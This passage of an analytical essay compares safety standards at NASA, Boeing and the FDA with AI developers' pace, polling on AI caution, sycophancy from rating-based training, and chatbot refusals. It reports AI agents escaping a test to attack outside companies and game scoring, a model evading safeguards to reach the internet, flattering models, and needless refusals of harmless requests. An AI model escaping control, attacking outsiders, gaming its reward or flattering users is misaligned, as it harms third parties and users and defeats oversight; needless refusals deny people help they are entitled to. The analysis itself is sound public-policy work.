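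The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the most damaging passages quote Boeing's own emails and minutes. Vaughan's theory explains only part of this case. NASA's engineers had grown used to a danger they discussed openly among themselves, whereas some Boeing employees chose their words to keep a regulator from looking closely. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations, in which case the regulations were also too weak.

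### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bore the risk? | Did the organisation gain from laxity? | Could outsiders see the standard? | Could anyone overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS drugs | Patients, from both bad drugs and delay | No; officials were more likely to face blame for a harmful drug | Yes | Congress and the president |
| Obesity implant | Patients who chose it | The maker did, the FDA did not | Mostly | The FDA could refuse approval; patients could decline the implant |
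| Challenger | The crew | Yes, by keeping to its schedule | Hardly | Senior NASA managers, who knew little about the dispute |
| 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | Yes, in sales and lower costs | No | The FAA, which lacked key facts |

In both disasters the organisation gained from being lax, and outsiders could not see the standard it actually applied. NASA and Boeing were well insulated from the public but exposed to deadlines, and Boeing was also under pressure from a competitor. The case for expert independence as a shield from pressure therefore depends on which pressures it keeps out. A board of engineers whom nobody can question is shielded from the wrong pressure if their employer needs the launch to go ahead.

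The power to overrule a standard did little good by itself. The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did not know what it was approving. AIDS activists had no formal power over the FDA, yet they changed its rules within a few years because the rules were public and activists could criticise them in detail. Critics of the railways could similarly challenge their published figures for the value of preventing a death.

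In all four cases, the decision-makers exposed other people to more danger than themselves, so who bore the risk is the least useful way to tell the cases apart. Consent matters more than it appears to in the table. An obesity patient could read about the implant's complications before agreeing to surgery. McAuliffe had agreed to fly in a shuttle, but the public did not know about the damage to the seals.

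A visible standard can also stay too strict for a long time. People with AIDS could campaign because they knew which drugs were waiting for approval, and many were young and well organised. But most people whom a delayed drug would have saved never find out, and patients with advanced pancreatic cancer rarely live long enough to run a campaign. Regulators therefore hear more from people harmed by approved drugs, which tends to make their standards stricter even if they have no bad motives.

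Four cases cannot establish much of this. They are famous because something went wrong or somebody protested, so they leave out cautious decisions that worked and exceptions that did no harm. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, including years in which flying became much safer, so delegation cannot be the whole explanation for the MAX. Both disasters involved hidden standards and a gain from laxity, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Anyone judging whether outsiders could "see" NASA's standard also knows how the flight ended, which may bias the judgement. A fairer test would examine every exception that NASA or the FAA allowed over some period and check whether the hidden ones led to accidents more often.

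## AI developers and the public: pace and catastrophic risk

Outsiders could hardly see the standards that NASA and Boeing actually applied. AI developers publish much more about how they handle dangerous models, and pollsters often ask people how much caution they want, so the developers' standards are easier to compare with the public's. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so the developers' standard on pace is looser than the public's, and most of the risk falls on people who did not choose it. Yet the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say that they also want to go more slowly.

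### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Three national polls took place within two weeks of each other in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and hacked another company. An Anthropic researcher had also publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* carries Reuters' account of its poll with Ipsos. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey by YouGov. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. The table paraphrases the polls' questions.

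| Poll | Dates | Adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Same | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of other countries? | Safe 73%, ahead 23% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
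| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The AP-NORC majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten people in that poll also thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Other answers favour the developers. Most people in the CBS survey thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, and many expected it to lead to medical discoveries. In the AP-NORC poll, about half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

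People can want AI to slow down and also want their country to stay ahead without contradicting themselves. A country with a nine-month lead could spend six more weeks on its next model and still be ahead. The two wishes conflict only when a slowdown would use up the lead. The Reuters question about priorities comes closest to measuring what people would choose in that case, but few people will reject developing something "safely and responsibly" when the question doesn't mention a downside.

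### What a change of wording does

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October shows how much poll results depend on the answers people can choose from. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. In the September Reuters poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact and 11% a positive one, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than three to one in the Reuters poll, but by less than three to two in the ABC poll. A campaigner could truthfully cite the ABC poll to say that most Americans think AI is bad for society, or the Reuters poll to say that most do not.

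In the ABC poll, people viewed AI more favourably when they considered its effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good for them personally. People surveyed about driverless cars showed a similar difference between what they wanted as buyers and what they thought right for everyone. A developer that judged public opinion by how many people use its product would miss this difference.

A third of respondents to the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The public is more worried than experts on average, but some people in the industry share this fear. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

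### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had people trade safety against other things. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

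People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as for either of the other features. But both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so those choices could not show a preference between safety and innovation. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that people picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time. This preference is clear but much weaker than the 73% to 23% split in the Reuters poll.

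The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to be statistically reliable. American polls therefore probably overstate how strongly the public as a whole wants caution. The experiment also left out catastrophic risks, which people might weigh differently from surveillance or job losses.

Two of the findings bear on whether developers should trust their own sense of the right balance. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more, which is some evidence against the view that the public would worry less if it understood the technology. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes the people who run AI companies, put less weight on safety than others did.

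### From a test result to a halt

A developer tests a model for the capabilities named in its frontier safety framework before release, and sometimes during training. The tests use tasks that stand in for the danger, such as guiding someone through the production of a pathogen. The framework requires safeguards if the model reaches a capability threshold, or if the developer cannot rule out that it has. Some safeguards prevent misuse, for example by blocking answers about weapons. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to hold the model back or stop training it.

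Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter filters and security because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability.

A developer can build as fast as it likes and still comply with its safety framework, as long as its safeguards keep up. Someone who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs, or about society having too little time to adjust, and this kind of framework addresses neither worry. Where a framework does commit a developer to slowing down, the commitment depends on the company being willing to stop when its safeguards are not ready.

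### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing its plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks its models pose.

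Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors continued. As further reasons, the company said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It also said that some of the security measures it had planned for later models were probably impossible for any company to achieve alone.

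Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept damaged seals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic keeps one framework to satisfy a Californian law and another that it actually means to follow. He therefore doubts that written requirements will bind a company that wants to get round them.

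Like a central bank's promise of low inflation, the pledge was easy to make long before it had to be kept. Anthropic's defenders can argue that an honest statement of when it would stop is better than a promise it would have broken. Anthropic also made the change in public, so critics could object within hours. But people who had taken comfort from the pledge had no say in its withdrawal, and they now bear a risk that Anthropic had said it would not impose on them.

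### The escapes and pauses of 2026

A few months later, several incidents tested how readily developers would stop. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

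According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training in August and moved resources to safety. Two weeks later, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

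These pauses show that developers will stop for a while even when rivals are close behind. The standards meant to prevent the incidents are less reassuring, because the companies stopped only after their agents had attacked outsiders who had not consented, and OpenAI's safeguards failed again within weeks of its first pause.

Anthropic's next delay came in November, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Alignment here means that a model reliably does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the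 delay.

This is very close to what the 2023 policy had promised, although Anthropic had dropped that promise nine months earlier. The company may therefore be more careful than its written policy requires. But its managers chose the delay and were free not to. The halt was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

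### If one developer stops alone

Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge is the main argument developers give for running risks the public would refuse. They argue that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the same technology anyway. The public would then face more danger, and the careful developer would have lost its influence.

Suppose there are two developers. If the careful one takes the lead, the chance of a disaster is *a*. If its rival does, the chance is *b*. The careful developer has a chance *s* of taking the lead if it carries on, and none if it stops. The chance of a disaster is then

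*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* if it carries on, and *b* if it stops.

Carrying on is safer than stopping whenever the risk of catastrophe is lower if the developer leads than if a rival does. If those risks are 10% and 12%, and the developer has even odds of leading, the overall risk is 11% if it carries on and 12% if it stops.

Critics reply that this reasoning can excuse almost anything, because the only comparison is between a developer and its rival. A developer could justify running a 10% chance of disaster because someone else would run a 12% chance. Each company can also believe that it is the careful one, and then none of them will stop.

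The calculation also assumes that the rival behaves the same whether the company stops or carries on. If a close race makes the rival cut its testing, so that *b* rises to 15%, carrying on gives 12.5%, which is worse than the 12% from stopping. Amodei (2026) acknowledges the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the improvement in safety practices has been worth the acceleration. His evidence is largely anecdotal. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz answers that drawing rivals into a race on both safety and AI development is not worth it if the best safety practices are still far from good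 enough.

The argument is also weaker against a delay than against stopping for good. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but it does not let a competitor take over the industry.

Even if the calculation is right, someone has to decide whether to act on it, and so far the companies have made that decision themselves. Isabelle Freiling, a communication researcher, said in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* that nobody would let Exxon decide how to regulate oil. She wants broad public debate because different groups bear different burdens and because debate would give the rules legitimacy. The competition argument also assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, when a legislature could change it. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* warns that politicians who describe AI as unstoppable make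 regulation seem hopeless before anyone has tried it.

### Developers who ask for a speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called this "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter the essay links to. He added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would give the public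 time to deliberate.

In the November essay, Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws to slow it down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not suggest what those levels should be.

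Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter waiting period of 14 days. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, and Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment. Still, the gap between two weeks and two or three months gives some idea of how much competition reduces caution. Amodei's stated view of the right pace is closer to the public's than his company's conduct is, so the public's disagreement with Anthropic over pace is less about values than about what one company will do while others are free to go faster.

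The companies' aims may differ from the public's in some respects. Lotz cites a report that some Anthropic employees have come to expect humanity to hand over authority safely to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on the same day as his November essay that humanity must keep control of its future, and they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If the report is accurate, those employees disagree with the eight in ten Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control, and a slower pace would not settle that disagreement.

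The US administration has favoured looser standards than either the public or the executives. Donald Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". According to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, his administration wants companies to regulate themselves and race ahead. In late November he said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but did not specify them. Amodei also worries about China, but he would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, which would leave companies some time for safety work.

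### Whether poll answers should bind anyone

A developer could agree that the public wants it to slow down and still not know what to do. The 55% who told Reuters that slowing would be good were not asked how long a slowdown should last or what they would give up for it, so they may include people who would be satisfied with six weeks and people who want ten years.

The polls also don't measure how much the issue matters to people. Someone who says in an interview that AI is moving too fast may never think about it when voting. People had some interest in the issue, since 69% in the Reuters poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many voters had no obvious way to express that opinion by voting. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and investors sold shares in AI companies.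 The election result is weak evidence of what the public wants from AI developers, because people were voting on other issues too.

Public opinion on AI is also changing. The Contrarian cites a Gallup finding that 47% of Americans under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Developers would find it hard to plan around a safety standard that changed with each poll.

These are reasons not to treat a poll percentage as an instruction, but they are much weaker reasons for a developer not to explain its pace. Different pollsters, using different questions, found that people who want more caution far outnumber those who want less, and the seven-country experiment found no difference between left and right in how much people favoured safety over innovation. Someone who thinks people should have a say in risks imposed on them can reasonably ask a developer that goes faster than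 the public wants to justify its pace, even if no poll can determine how fast it should go.

Developers would learn more from questions that stated the trade-off, as the rail researchers' questions did. A pollster could ask people to choose between a six-week delay and a one-year delay, after explaining how much each might postpone medicines and let China gain ground.

### Would the public regulate too much?

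Some people would give the public less influence because they expect it to demand too much safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where public opinion has reacted strongly to accidents. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal replaced nuclear power. Those deaths attracted far less attention than Fukushima, just as few people notice the patients who die while a regulator considers a useful drug.

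If the public regulated AI as Germany regulated nuclear power, the losses could be larger, and people might never find out what they had missed. Amodei thinks AI might cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

How serious this is depends on the length of the delay. Suppose AI will eventually save a million lives a year, and a six-week delay means about 115,000 of those lives are lost. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 70,000. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by more than 1 in 800. Very few Americans asked for AI to stop, so polls so far give little support to the fear of a German-style shutdown, although one frightening accident could change that.

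The calculation also shows that how a delay is used matters as much as its length, because a delay that doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe leads to deaths without preventing any. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work on safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell the public whether this makes the next model safer, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic will make that judgement itself, and it has investors who will expect a return on the $81.3 billion it raised when it listed its shares in November.

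## AI developers and their users: what people ask for and what is refused

AI companies accept more risk than the public wants when setting the pace of development, but they are often stricter with their own customers than those customers would like. Someone who asks a chatbot for an erotic story or for help with a risky diet may get a refusal or a warning. But users also influence a model's behaviour by rating its answers, and those ratings can lead a developer to fall short of its own standards.

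### How ratings teach a model to flatter

Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one common scoring method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such comparisons don't record why someone preferred an answer or how strongly. An answer therefore gets the same credit whether it helped the person or only pleased them.

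Suppose a man asks whether his business plan is any good, and it isn't. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for how much he likes it, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer gives accuracy and liking equal weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.75 to 0.70. If liking counts for 60% of the score, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.72. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though nobody intended it to flatter anyone.

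The result is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as models exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user reported that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

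The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback and its memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it.

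Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the updated model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Similarly, the engineers who warned about the Challenger launch lost their argument because managers wanted data to support the warning.

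OpenAI's written standard was stricter than its users' ratings, but it relied on the ratings when deciding to release the model. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who later regret the advice they received, but would do less for someone who stays happy for years with a chatbot that never tells him he is wrong. In its second post, OpenAI went further and promised to block a launch if testers' judgement or indirect measurements gave cause for concern, even if users liked the model.

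A less flattering model can be worse in other ways. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors on all six measures than the one released three weeks earlier. Its score on a test of mental-health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. Since OpenAI changed length and tone together, it is unclear from these figures whether either change caused the decline.

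### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models side with the user and what effect this has. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

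The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. That figure needs care. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the study with the same title, explain that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the writer about half the time.

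The other figure concerns statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A summary from Stanford (2026) reports that the models endorsed the behaviour in 47% of the answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of some 6,500 answers did either, so clear endorsements made up roughly a tenth of the total. It is still worrying that models approved of the act nearly half the time when they took a side.

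The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table compares people who got support with people who got criticism.

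| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the supportive chatbot more and said they would be more likely to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest".

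The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and some people who felt more justified may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, using models that developers have since replaced. Still, the study gives good evidence that users' immediate ratings don't reliably show whether advice is helping them. A developer that optimises for those ratings also isn't consistently following its users' stated preferences, since truthfulness was the quality people requested most often in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's texts.

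### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In the 2025 version of their study, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop preferring flattery once they recognise it, but some GPT-4o users still wanted it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people protested. Some found the new model cold, and some had come to treat the old one as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Altman said that month that some users had asked for the flattering version of ChatGPT back because nobody in their lives had ever encouraged them.

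OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and its admirers protested again. The figure understates demand, since users of the free version could not choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people, and many of them cared far more about GPT-4o than the average user cares about any model. They had read about its flattery in the news by then, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain why they wanted it.

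Their protest shows that warmth has a value that a test of accuracy will miss, though it doesn't show that flattery was good for them. A developer might have kept most of what they liked, since a model can be kind to someone without telling him that he is always right. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply's effect on people's judgement depended on whether it took their side, and that making it friendlier or more formal did not significantly change that effect.

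Other users complain about needless refusals. XSTest, a set of test questions published in 2023, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of these. Some people whose requests Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed called safety restrictions censorship or political correctness. Developers rarely learn what harm such refusals cause, because someone who gave up on a medical question seldom writes to say what happened next.

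### Immediate wishes and long-term interests

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written guidelines against flattery. According to the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It should also avoid encouraging emotional dependence on it at the expense of users' relationships with others. If a user's plan seems unwise, the model may point out the risks but should not try to impose its own agenda.

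In its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally "err on the side of their autonomy".

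Anthropic treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, a test close to the idea of a considered preference. A shopkeeper, for example, might be content never to learn the code behind her website. OpenAI depends more on ranked rules, and Anthropic more on the model's judgement of each case. Rules are easier for outsiders to check but fit unusual users badly. A model using its judgement can serve those users better, but it has to guess from a few paragraphs of text what a stranger would want on reflection.

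### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI's 2025 survey of public preferences showed that its standard on sexual content is stricter than many of its users want. In August that year, an interviewer asked Sam Altman to name a decision that had been good for the world but not for winning. He answered that OpenAI hadn't "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", 404 Media reported.

Two months later, Sam Altman announced that erotica would be available to verified adults in December and said that existing restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the change to the age limits on films. He also wrote that "without being paternalistic we will attempt to help users achieve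 their long-term goals".

These two aims can conflict. A user who wants to spend less time alone with a chatbot may still ask it for another chapter tonight. Altman's remark about the police is also incomplete, because the fact that nobody elected OpenAI counts as much against it deciding to offer erotica to hundreds of millions of people as against it deciding not to.

OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" in December, and in March 2026 it postponed the feature again to work on things that mattered to more users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company told Axios it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Android Authority reported that the company wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional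 attachment before deciding.

OpenAI probably had other motives too. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026) notes that investors were worried and that OpenAI was dropping side projects to focus on business customers. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed the feature, had lost her job. OpenAI says this was because of a sex discrimination case against her, not her opposition, and she denies the allegation. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the plan still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

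### Three grounds for refusing one story

If a 40-year-old woman asks a chatbot for an erotic story, the developer might refuse because the story could harm someone else, harm her, or embarrass the company.

If she wants the story to feature a colleague by name, the first ground applies, because the colleague has not agreed to appear in it and could be humiliated if it reached the office. Neither the woman's willingness to take risks with her own life nor the principle of treating adults like adults changes this. Altman also said that OpenAI would still not allow things that harm other people, according to Denník Štandard's *ChatGPT launches erotica chatbot, faces further criticism*.

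If she invents the characters, the developer needs a different reason to refuse. It may fear that she will become attached to the chatbot and stop seeing her friends. Emotional dependence was among the concerns of OpenAI's staff and investors, according to Business Today (2026). But a request for one story is hardly evidence of dependence. The developer would have a better case for stepping in after seeing her spend every evening for a month in such conversations, and even then it could start by asking her about them.

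If she reads two such stories a year and nothing suggests that they harm her, the only remaining reason to refuse is the company's reputation. A company may decline to sell a lawful product, as a bookshop may decline to stock erotica. Its reputation may also reflect public values to some extent, since bad headlines often concern things that many people disapprove of. But headlines, like public estimates of deaths, are skewed towards vivid cases, so they are an unreliable measure of harm.

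A refusal of this kind protects the company, not the woman, and the company should not tell her it is for safety. Defenders of the ban on openly gay service members did something similar when they presented a concern about privacy as one about military cohesion. Anthropic is fairly open about this reason for refusing. Under its constitution, Claude may weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people.

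OpenAI's decision to shelve erotica drew on all three grounds. Staff and investors also worried that children would see explicit material, which would harm people other than the adults who asked for it. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions growing concern about the risks to society and to the company's reputation. Outsiders don't know how much each ground counted, so they can't tell what evidence would change the decision. Good research on emotional attachment might resolve concerns about attachment but not about the company's reputation.

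### Overruling an informed adult

Harm to the user is the most disputed of the three grounds. Suppose a healthy man wants to fast for five days, drinking only water. He has read about the dangers, knows that doctors advise against it, and asks a chatbot to help him plan.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do or refrain from anything. A man who asks an AI model for help with a fast knows why it matters to him, perhaps for religious reasons, and the developer does not. A refusal may also make him less safe, because he may fast anyway without a list of the symptoms that should make him stop. Because one model serves hundreds of millions of people, its developer's opinion about fasting can affect far more people than any single doctor's.

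A defender of refusal can reply that Mill was writing about compulsion. A chatbot that declines to help doesn't force the man to do anything, and he can find a plan elsewhere. Few people would say a personal trainer wrongs a client by refusing to supervise a fast she considers dangerous. The developer also can't confirm that he is healthy or an adult. Some people who send the same message will have an eating disorder, and the model can't tell from the message which ones do.

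Suppose one in every hundred people who ask for a detailed plan has an eating disorder, and the plan would harm that person 200 times as much as it would help each of the others. Refusing everyone then does less harm than helping everyone. If the ratio is 20 to one, helping everyone is better. In the first case, the developer withholds the plan from 99 people to protect the hundredth, rather than to protect the 99 from themselves. The developer should explain this when it refuses, since users may accept a restriction that protects other people more readily than the suggestion that they can't judge their own interests.

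These arguments justify fewer refusals on the second ground than developers' habits might suggest. When a developer knows that a user is an informed adult, concern for his welfare is a good reason to warn him, answer truthfully and decline to encourage him, all of which leave the decision to him. It is a much weaker reason to withhold lawful help that he still wants after the warning. The case for withholding it is stronger if the harm is severe and permanent, or if there are signs that his judgement is impaired.

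Refusing to flatter is easier to justify than refusing a task. If a model points out a flaw in a man's business plan, he can still go ahead, and he is better informed than if it had praised the plan to please him. A developer whose model flatters him therefore interferes with his autonomy, even though he will rate the response highly. This does not apply to someone who asks for encouragement and knows that he will get nothing else, because the praise does not deceive him.

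### Teenagers and people in crisis

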